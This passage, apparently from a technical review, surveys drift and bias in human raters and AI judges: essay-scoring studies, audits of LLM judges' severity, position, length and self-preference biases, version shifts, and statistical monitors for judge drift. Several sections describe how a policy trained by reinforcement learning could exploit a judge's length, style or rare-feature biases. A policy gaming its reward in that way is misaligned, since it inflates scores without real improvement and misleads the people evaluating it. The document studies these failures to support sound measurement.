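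Park also describes work by McKinley and Boulet, who followed raters of clinical skills for three months and found that some drifted significantly even within a sample chosen for stability. Attempts to prevent drift have had limited success. Wilson and Case gave raters feedback on their severity every half day, but significant drift remained.

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied observers who rated the lessons of 458 middle school teachers over two years. They separated changes in teaching from changes in the observers, both as a group and individually. Teaching quality changed little. The observers drifted a great deal in their first days, kept drifting for nearly two years, and grew further apart in severity. But these trends explained less of the variation in scores than the overall differences between observers did, as in Uto's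 four days of ratings.

In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found that individual raters' severity on England's national writing test for 14-year-olds was unstable over time, but they found no significant trend for the raters as a group. The group's average alone would not have shown the individual changes.

The practical effect of rater drift can be tiny. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes school tests whose final scores span 432 to 582 points, depending on the test. Drift changed those scores by an estimated total of less than one point over successive administrations. This may be partly because the changes went in different directions. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, raters scored short answers in English slightly more strictly over time, and essay raters became a little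 stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

Park's own simulations suggest another reason why drift in severity can be fairly harmless, which is that a team can correct for it by modeling its raters. Park used a model that estimates each rater's thresholds and then sorts essays into quality levels. Shifting the thresholds had almost no effect on how accurately the model sorted the essays. Changing how well raters could tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect, because a model can't recover distinctions that the raters didn't make.

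### People who label data for AI

There is less data on AI labelling. OpenAI's summarisation team checked its raters' agreement with researchers throughout the 2020 project, but an overall agreement rate doesn't show how any one rater's standard changes over time.

Raters are easier to follow over time when their task has right answers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick's *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first hundred images with the second hundred and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. If everyone had held steady at 95%, chance would have produced only one or two such drops. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so the drops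 weren't simply due to harder images.

Large declines were rare in this short task, occurring in 18 of 2,571 people (0.7%). They took different forms. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for roughly 20 images near the middle of the session and then recovered completely, while passing nine of ten attention checks. A third improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so a team can't rely on such checks to find raters whose accuracy declines.

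Mou and colleagues simulated experts with the accuracy curves of these three workers to measure how much accuracy is lost by ignoring such drift. They then built systems that either classified each image themselves or passed it to the expert. Systems that took the expert's drift into account were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that assumed constant reliability. The team picked these three workers because they drifted, so the loss would be much smaller for a typical worker.

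A team can't check preference ratings against correct answers, but it can check whether each person rates consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated or very similar items in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In 20% of the near-identical pairs in PRISM, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

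These inconsistencies are large, but they aren't evidence of drift, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test for a trend over time. A person who rates a greeting 10, 50 and 100 probably has no firm opinion about greetings. Most of this inconsistency belongs in the noise term of the sum used earlier.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rater inconsistency is worse than noise because it shifts ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this link may come from the rating scale itself, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency, so high ratings and consistent ratings tend to go together whatever people believe.

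### Drift that raters share

As the previous section explained, drift averages out across raters only if they drift independently. To see how much remains, suppose every rater's severity moves by a shared amount with standard deviation $c$, plus an individual amount with standard deviation $s$ that is independent of everyone else's. The average of $R$ raters then typically moves by

$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{s^2}{R}}$$

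If $c$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.3, the average of ten raters moves by about 0.14, and the average of a thousand still moves by 0.10.

A rough check of Uto's severities shows no sign that the ordinary raters became stricter or more lenient together. Each one's severity varied from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If those changes were independent, the average of all ten should vary by about $0.11/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.03 to 0.04, and it varied by about 0.02. The check is possible because the random order put each essay on different days for different raters. If everyone had become stricter on the third day, that day's scores would have been low compared with the scores that the same essays received on other days.

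Leckie and Baird's raters moved individually, but the classroom observers drifted as a group, especially at the start. New observers all learning the same scheme have an obvious reason to change together. The time of day could be another shared cause. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Adding more radiologists in the late morning wouldn't cancel a shared change like this.

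Stress might act in the same way on people who label AI responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that workers could carry strain from moderating violent content into preference ranking for the same contractor, or that the ranking itself may expose them to prompts about abuse, self-harm and other distressing subjects. They suggest that strained raters would come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. This is still a hypothesis, since the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and nobody has shown that strain changed the preference labels behind any particular model.

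The hypothesis predicts that a rater's preferences will shift as exposure to distressing material accumulates, that the shift will be strongest on emotionally charged prompts, and that raters who share working conditions will shift at about the same time. Finding that preferences stay stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions would weaken the hypothesis. The most direct test requires records of which rater saw what and when, and companies rarely publish those.

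Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also propose an audit of public models to check whether their answers become unusually validating on distressing prompts but stay ordinary on neutral ones. This pattern would be much weaker evidence, because a company may have deliberately made its model warm towards people in distress.

### When the work changes the standard

Besides circumstances that cause fatigue or stress, the items being rated can also shift a rater's standard. This matters for AI training because training changes what raters see.

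In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell. As blue dots became rare, these participants started to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the experimenters warned people about it or paid them to be consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

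Suppose raters check 1,000 answers a week for harm. In week 1, 200 are harmful and 100 are borderline, and the raters flag only the harmful ones. By week 3, training has cut the harmful answers to 40, while 100 are still borderline. Because harmful answers are now rare, the raters also flag 60 of the borderline ones. They report 100 harmful answers, so harm seems to have halved when it actually fell by 80%. If the team trains on these labels, the model also learns to avoid the kind of borderline answers that the same raters accepted two weeks earlier.

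Every rater who sees the model's current answers is exposed to the same change, so this drift is likely to be shared. A frozen judge that scores each answer separately would be immune, because it has no memory of how common harmful answers used to be. (The numbers are invented, and Levari and colleagues didn't study AI training.)

People who teach a learner directly can shift their standard in a similar way. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog. The dog's final performance was the same for everyone, but its earlier performance varied. People who had watched the dog improve gave that final performance more positive feedback than people who had watched it get worse, so they were judging the dog partly against its earlier performance.

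In the simplest version of this behaviour, a rater scores each answer by how far it is above or below the policy's current average. If that average rises from 50 to 60 to 70, an answer worth 65 gets +15, then +5, then −5. The average rating would stay at zero however much the policy improved.

Whether this counts as an error depends on how the team uses the scores. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning already uses such a quantity, the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. They designed a learning algorithm that treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Such a rater does no harm in GRPO either, because GRPO cancels any offset shared by every answer in a group.

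As with drift in severity, the problem arises when a team pools scores from different weeks. If an answer worth 55 gets +5 in the first week and an answer worth 65 gets −5 in the third, a reward model trained on both scores would learn that the worse answer is better.

### What observation leaves open

In most of these studies, researchers observed raters at work without controlling what they rated, so it is hard to tell why scores changed. Briggs and Alzen (2019), in *Making Inferences About Teacher Observation Scores Over Time*, point out that a teacher's observation score depends partly on the rater, the lesson and the time of year, and that the time of year is the easiest to overlook.

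*DRIFT happens, sometimes* analyses five administrations of a medical exam in which candidates perform tasks at 12 stations. Candidates scored earlier seemed to have an advantage, which is consistent with examiners growing stricter over time. The same pattern would appear if examiners stayed equally strict but stronger candidates had earlier slots. Random scheduling would remove this second explanation, as random essay order did in Uto's study, and so would having examiners rescore old performances.

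Randomising the order doesn't reveal a bias that all the raters share from the start. If Uto's ten raters had all overvalued long essays on each of the four days, their severities would have looked just as steady.

Rater drift in AI preference data is mostly unmeasured. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same people had rated similar items more than once, and they note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to measure drift. The best estimates of long-term drift therefore come from studies of trained examiners who use detailed scoring guides. People who compare chatbot answers often have looser criteria and see material that changes with every new model, so their standards may well drift more.

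## Audits of AI judges: how large and how constant their biases are

AI judges are easier to study than human raters because researchers can have many judges score the same essays repeatedly. Sunkavalli did this with 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and applied the tests that educational researchers use on human examiners.

The judges scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which gives essays up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had already scored independently. Each judge scored every essay three times, except one that its provider withdrew before the English round. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and planned analysis before data collection began, and several of the predictions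 failed.

### A 219-point spread

The table compares some of the judges with the human scores on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

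The most lenient and the strictest of the 12 judges were 219 points apart on the same essays, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, although one scored the essays 149 points higher on average.

The reason is in the formula for correlation. If $x_i$ is the judge's score for essay $i$ and $y_i$ is the human score,

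$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation uses only the difference between each score and that scorer's own average, so a severity offset cancels out, as it does in GRPO. A team that picks its judge by correlation therefore learns nothing about the offset.

The human scores came from essay-correction websites that didn't record who scored each essay, so nobody can tell how strict the scorers were. It is therefore uncertain whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too strict. The 219-point gap is unaffected because it is a difference between two judges.

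Sunkavalli had also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Some judges swapped places, but the largest swap was .029, well below the .107 that chance could produce. The test could have missed smaller effects, but the result fits the arithmetic of the earlier sections, where an offset mattered much less for comparisons than for pass marks.

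### Comparison with human raters

On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. Eleven judges' averages would usually span a wider range than two raters' even if both groups were equally variable, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. Every judge was stricter than the raters on all four sets of essays.

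That multiple depends heavily on how closely two particular people agree. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had two certified raters and ten AI models score 120 texts by 30 American students of Chinese. They estimated each rater's severity in logits, the unit of the Rasch model, with higher numbers meaning stricter scoring. For overall scores, the two people were 0.61 logits apart. Nine of the ten models fell between −0.37 and 0.50, and Gemini 2.0 was far stricter at 1.25.

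By Sunkavalli's comparison, the spread among the models in these estimates is only about 1.1 times the spread among the people. When the same people and models scored separate traits, such as language use, the ratio was about 6. It rose because the gap between the two people fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the models' spread shrank only a little.

One of the two raters had also coached the models with scored examples, which may have brought the models closer to the human standard. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against using such a small sample to rank models.

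AI judges can differ enormously in severity, but so can people, as Uto's ordinary raters did. A well-run scoring programme can achieve very close agreement, as in Sunkavalli's English data, but people comparing chatbot answers may agree much less closely.

### Repeats and temperature

A judge's severity barely changes when it scores the same work again. Sunkavalli ran most of the study at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in a model's output, then rescored some essays at temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness. The average score changed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for any of the 11 judges tested.

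Individual scores are less steady. Sunkavalli split the variation in the Portuguese scores into components, and taking square roots gives their typical sizes in points:

| Source of variation | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Differences in severity between judges | 64 |
| A judge's repeatable disagreement about particular essays | 59 |
| Rescoring the same essay with the same judge | 43 |

Averaging several runs reduces only the last of these. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two raters were from each other, although Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would be as accurate as trained humans.

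The middle row shows that an offset alone does not fully describe a judge's bias. After each judge's average severity is subtracted, the stable disagreement that remains between judges is nearly as large as the differences in severity. This remaining disagreement depends on the essay, so it belongs in $b(y)$, the response-dependent bias. It does not include any bias that all 12 judges share.

AI judges and people also seem to go wrong on different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 AI judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They measured how far each summary's ratings strayed from a Rasch model's predictions. With only the expert raters and the larger judges included, the two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of .69, but the sizes of their deviations from the model had a correlation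 of only .09. The judges were especially erratic when rating a summary's consistency with its source, and the people when rating its coherence.

### Weak and strong work

On the Portuguese essays, the judges' severity varied with essay quality. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect judge. Human scores contain noise, so the essays with the highest human scores include some that were scored too high by chance. An accurate judge would score those essays lower and seem harsh on the top group. This effect, called regression to the mean, would also make the judge seem lenient on the bottom group.

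The English essays allowed a better test because each had two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose random errors were independent of the first's. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges still became harsher relative to the second rater as quality rose. One set showed no such pattern, and the remaining set, made up of long narratives, showed the reverse. Severity therefore varies with quality on some tasks, and a team has to measure the direction for itself.

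Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found the same squeezing of scores towards the middle in a medical task. In the clock drawing test, a patient draws a clock and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. AI models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. The effect persisted when the researchers showed GPT-5 five examples of every score, and when they took the clinical language out of the prompt. Image models trained on the human scores reproduced the spread of scores much better, so noise in the human scores probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

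GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but a model that never gave a 0 or a 5 could reach 100% on that measure.

A compressed scale also understates progress. Suppose a judge adds 5 points to answers worth 40 and subtracts 5 from answers worth 80. If training raises a model from 40 to 80, the judge's scores rise only from 45 to 75, which understates the improvement by a quarter. The team would see the same scores from a rater who started 5 points too generous and became 10 points stricter during training.

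### New versions

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models. A positive shift in the table means the newer model was more lenient on the Portuguese essays. The last column gives a 90% interval for the change in weighted kappa.

| Version change | Shift in score | Change in agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 |
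| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family, with Claude Sonnet becoming more lenient and then much stricter. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would report that scores fell by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if its students wrote equally well in both years.

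Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version of a judge changes in severity while its agreement with humans stays the same. That prediction failed, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A team that tracks weighted kappa would have some warning, since an offset pushes judge and human scores into different categories and lowers kappa. Tracking correlation would not have helped, since it rose from .51 to .53 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

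These judges all ran on one company's servers, so the software serving the model could have partly caused a shift. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out for three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download, by using fixed copies of the model files. The judges scored machine learning research proposals, and each pair behaved differently.

- Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and was more lenient at every level of quality.
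- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. The average shift was only 0.11. The new version also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, so this may well have been an improvement, but no single offset describes it.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals.

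Changing the temperature didn't fix the Mistral failure, but rewording the prompt partly did. The failure didn't occur when the same model reviewed code, so a judge that is useless on one task can evidently work well on another.

Newer judges don't reliably have smaller biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax models. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a robust gain in accuracy. Stronger judges had less position and length bias, but still had some.

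### Position

An AI judge comparing two answers may favour the one it reads first or the one it reads last. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges by showing each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, choosing one position in about 69% of comparisons.

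Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, though a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1.

Other audits find position bias in most settings they examine. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges on average favoured the first answer in all five languages and on all five criteria tested. Long answers can worsen the bias. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different answer each time, for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

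Position bias is one of the easier biases to manage because it depends on the layout of the prompt, which the policy doesn't control. Randomising the order of the answers prevents any type of answer from gaining a lasting advantage, so the bias acts mainly as noise.

### Length and style

The policy controls the length of its answers, so it could exploit a judge's bias towards length. Published estimates of this bias range from almost nothing to enormous, largely because the audits measure different things.

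Norman and colleagues tested whether 21 AI judges tend to pick the longer of two ordinary answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that length bias had become much less of a practical concern, at least with their prompt.

*PRIMEAPE* compared how much AI judges and people favour longer answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 points more than humans did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models favoured them slightly less than humans did. Norman and colleagues had also tested Llama 3.3 70B and found a correlation of 0.001.

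Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether a worse answer can win by being longer. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and used another AI model to make the worse answer wordier and the better one more concise. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. Among the judges that write out a verdict, the share of correct verdicts reversed by these edits ranged from 11% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 74% (Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging).

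The last question matters most for training, because a policy trained with reinforcement learning can produce wordy bad answers even if they are rare in ordinary data. A near-zero correlation on ordinary pairs doesn't rule out that weakness.

Zhou and colleagues' percentages may overstate bias because they count only verdicts that went from right to wrong. Across the 12 biases they tested, their edits turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's right verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right, so much of its apparent bias may be instability. For Auto-J-13B, the figures were 1,149 and 201, a clear shift in one direction.

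They also tested reward models. Two of them were almost equally accurate on unedited pairs, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but the edits reversed 23% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11% of the second's. Attractive formatting reversed between 20% and 50% of the reward models' correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also reports a style bias whose size varied more than sevenfold in its tests, and suggests that this bias could penalise models that use less markdown, the markup for headings and bold text.

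### A judge's own answers

A judge may give its own answers higher scores because it is biased or because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separated the two by using verdicts from other models as a reference for quality. It found that the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data both affected the bias. The reference models may have biases too, so this method measures self-preference relative to other judges.

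In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections rather than generated text, to avoid differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

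The two results suggest different risks for training. A team can leave labels out of the prompt, but a preference for a familiar style is harder to remove, and a policy could learn to write in that style.

### What has to stay fixed

Small changes in the prompt can change an AI judge's scores even when the model stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed between 20% and 46% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset. Adding a sample answer worth 5 points changed 35% to 49% of them, although it generally improved agreement with humans.

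Sunkavalli found something similar with a reworded scoring guide. The judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to strict in Portuguese, but the order changed considerably in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' scores by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

A frozen judge therefore needs all of the following to stay the same:

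- the model's weights, and preferably the software that runs them
- the full prompt, including the scoring guide, its order, the score labels and any examples or reference answers
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the rule for turning the output into a score
- the information the judge gets about each answer, such as who wrote it
- the procedure for ordering answers in a comparison

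Someone who uses a company's hosted judge can control most of these, but not the weights or the software. Zhang and Yang point out that even a date-stamped version of a hosted model isn't guaranteed to have frozen weights. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 under the same prompt, scores became stricter by 0.73 standard deviations. That change was announced, but others may not be, so Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in spring 2026.

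### What a fixed set of responses can't show

If a team meets all these conditions, the judge's rule is constant, and an audit can measure its errors on a given set of responses very precisely. Applying the result to other responses is harder. When Sunkavalli compared the same judges on the Portuguese and English essays, their severity relative to humans shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The two sets differed in language, genre and scoring guide, so the cause is unclear, but an offset estimated on one set would have been badly wrong for the other.

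A policy's answers may differ even more from the answers in an audit, since students wrote Sunkavalli's essays without knowing what the judges rewarded. Zhou and colleagues came closer to a policy's behaviour by editing answers to mislead the judge, but they could test only the 12 biases they had thought of.

Audits are most likely to miss rare errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that makes the judge score it one point too high. A random sample of 2,377 answers, the same number as Sunkavalli's essays, has a 79% chance of containing none of them, in which case the audit would miss the error. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ and all answers otherwise scoring equally, training against that judge would raise the feature's share from 0.01% to 69%.

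## Monitoring tests: which error is easier to detect

Drift is easier to detect than a fixed bias. To find drift, a team only has to score the same answers again and compare the results with the earlier scores. Such comparisons can't reveal a fixed bias, so finding one requires an outside standard.

### Scoring the same answer twice

If a rater or judge scores answer $y$ at time $t_1$ and again at $t_2$, the sum used earlier gives the difference between the two ratings as

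$$\text{rating}_{t_2}(y) - \text{rating}_{t_1}(y) = d(t_2) - d(t_1) + \text{noise}$$

The answer's true quality is part of both ratings and cancels out when the two are compared, so nobody needs to know it to detect drift. If an examiner gave a hundred essays an average of 70 in January and gives the same essays an average of 60 in June, the examiner has become stricter, whatever average the essays deserve.

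The severity offset and the response-dependent bias cancel out too, so a frozen judge passes every rescoring test, however wrong its standard is.

Finding a fixed bias takes a second scorer, usually a person. If $J$ marks the judge's errors and $H$ the human's,

$$\text{judge}(y) - \text{human}(y) = [s_J + b_J(y)] - [s_H + b_H(y)] + \text{noise}$$

True quality cancels out again, but now the difference between the judge's bias and the human's remains. If both add 10 points to long answers, the comparison doesn't detect the bias.

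### Rescoring by judges and by people

An AI judge normally has no record of earlier calls, so a team can rescore the same 200 answers every day without yesterday's scores influencing today's.

A new version of a judge may have seen a public item during training, though. Zhang and Yang asked their judges whether they recognised the research proposals they were scoring, and counted a proposal as recognised only if the judge gave its correct title. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. Scores shifted more between versions on recognised proposals, but these were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause. Keeping the anchor set private avoids the risk that a judge has trained on it.

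People do remember things they have rated, but *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* distinguishes recognising an image from recalling the rating they gave it. Only recall matters here, because people like to be consistent. A rater who would now give an essay 60 may give it 70 again after remembering the earlier score, which hides the drift.

The usual remedies are to shuffle the items and to wait. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* recommends random orders and considers a gap of seven weeks adequate when people view the same images twice. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, radiologists waited more than six months before rereading a set of scans. With gaps this long, repeated items can't be used to catch a rater who grows stricter over an afternoon. Randomly assigning new items works better for that, as in Uto's essay study.

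Even without memory effects, a changed rating can have several causes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI responses, then rated some of them again after a long delay, in reversed order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. Those averages ignore the direction of each change, so noise alone could produce them.

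People may also learn between the first scoring and the second. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, then labelled the same material again after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But perfect agreement would have meant that nobody had improved. Rescoring can show that a standard changed, but not whether it got better.

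Testing programmes can avoid the memory problem by giving old papers to their current scorers, because scorers who never saw a paper can't recall its score. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, by Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, examines this practice. The comparison measures the standard of the whole group, including any effect of staff turnover, but it is a poor measure of any one scorer's drift.

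### Choosing which papers to rescore

The choice of which old papers to rescore can make raters appear to drift when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, compare three ways of choosing them. A proportional sample has the same mix of scores as the original papers, a balanced sample has equal numbers of each score, and a mixed sample is half proportional and half balanced.

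Suppose a question is worth 1 or 2 points. Of 1,000 papers, 900 deserve a 2 and 100 deserve a 1, and raters give the wrong score 10% of the time. They give a 1 to 180 papers, 90 of which deserve a 2. If raters with exactly the same standard rescore everything, 90 of those 180 papers go up to a 2 and 90 of the other 820 go down to a 1, so the average stays at 1.82.

This does not hold in a balanced sample, because half the papers with a score of 1 go up but only 11% of those with a score of 2 go down.

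| Sample of 100 papers | Original average | Average on rescoring | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (18 ones, 82 twos) | 1.82 | 1.82 | none |
| Mixed (34 ones, 66 twos) | 1.66 | 1.76 | 0.10 more lenient |
| Balanced (50 ones, 50 twos) | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 more lenient |

This is regression to the mean again, but the usual analysis, a paired t-test of old scores against new ones, treats it as drift. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. The t-test's false alarm rate was far too high with a balanced sample and usually too high with a mixed one. Only the proportional sample kept it under control.

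The drawback of always using proportional samples is that rare scores hardly appear. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American school students, uses a mixed design partly so that there are enough papers at every score to show what scorers are getting wrong.

The alternative is to compare like with like. On the first occasion, a second rater also scores some of the papers. Among papers that first got a score of $k$, let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average of those second scores and $\bar{y}_k$ the average on rescoring. The best-performing statistic combines the differences,

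$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

where $w_k$ is the frequency of score $k$ in the original scoring and $s_k$ is the standard error of the difference. In the example, papers with a first score of 1 average 1.5 from the second rater and 1.5 on rescoring, so the difference is zero whatever the sample.

This statistic gave false alarms about 2% of the time under all three designs and detected an average of 79% of the simulated changes. Detection was nearly perfect when severity moved by a full standard deviation of response quality, but weaker for smaller shifts and with only 50 papers. Detection was also low when severity stayed the same and only the scorers' ability to tell good responses from bad changed.

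The same problem arises when a team picks its anchors using noisy scores that an AI judge gave earlier. Choosing anchors at random, or by some other measure of quality, avoids it.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Suppose a company uses an AI judge to score its chatbot's answers every day, and the average score falls. Either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li proved that only a change in the judge can change the scores of fixed items, and used this result to build a monitor.

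The monitor starts with an anchor set of 200 answers with human scores. After every fifth new answer from the chatbot, the current judge rescores an anchor picked at random. If scores run from 0 to 1, the gap is

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2}$$

so a gap of 0.5 means perfect agreement. The baseline, $g_0$, is the average gap for the judge in use at the start.

The monitor then places imaginary bets that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies its stake by

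$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

and the bet that it has become more lenient uses $g - g_0$ instead. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, may depend only on earlier anchors, and a cap keeps the stake from going below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow.

Suppose the baseline is 0.55 and the judge becomes stricter, so that every gap is now 0.45. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors. A shift of 0.036 in the gap, about a third as large, takes 131 anchors.

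The alarm goes off when any stake reaches $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of scoring criteria and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 100. By Ville's inequality, a stake that isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. There are ten bets, two for each criterion, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often anyone checks.

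Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but 20 independent tests give at least one 64% of the time. Li describes rerunning a z-test after every new score as standard industry practice.

A second monitor watches for falling scores on the chatbot's new answers. If it raises an alarm, the team waits for a set number of further answers, called the guard window. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the window closes and "system" if it doesn't. If both have changed, the verdict is still "judge", because a changed judge makes the evidence against the system unreliable.

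### How the monitor performed

Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2 (an AI assistant's answers) and the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's summarisation project. For each dataset, Li used stored scores to simulate 60 streams of 1,200 answers, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. The switch raised average scores by at most 0.07 on most criteria.

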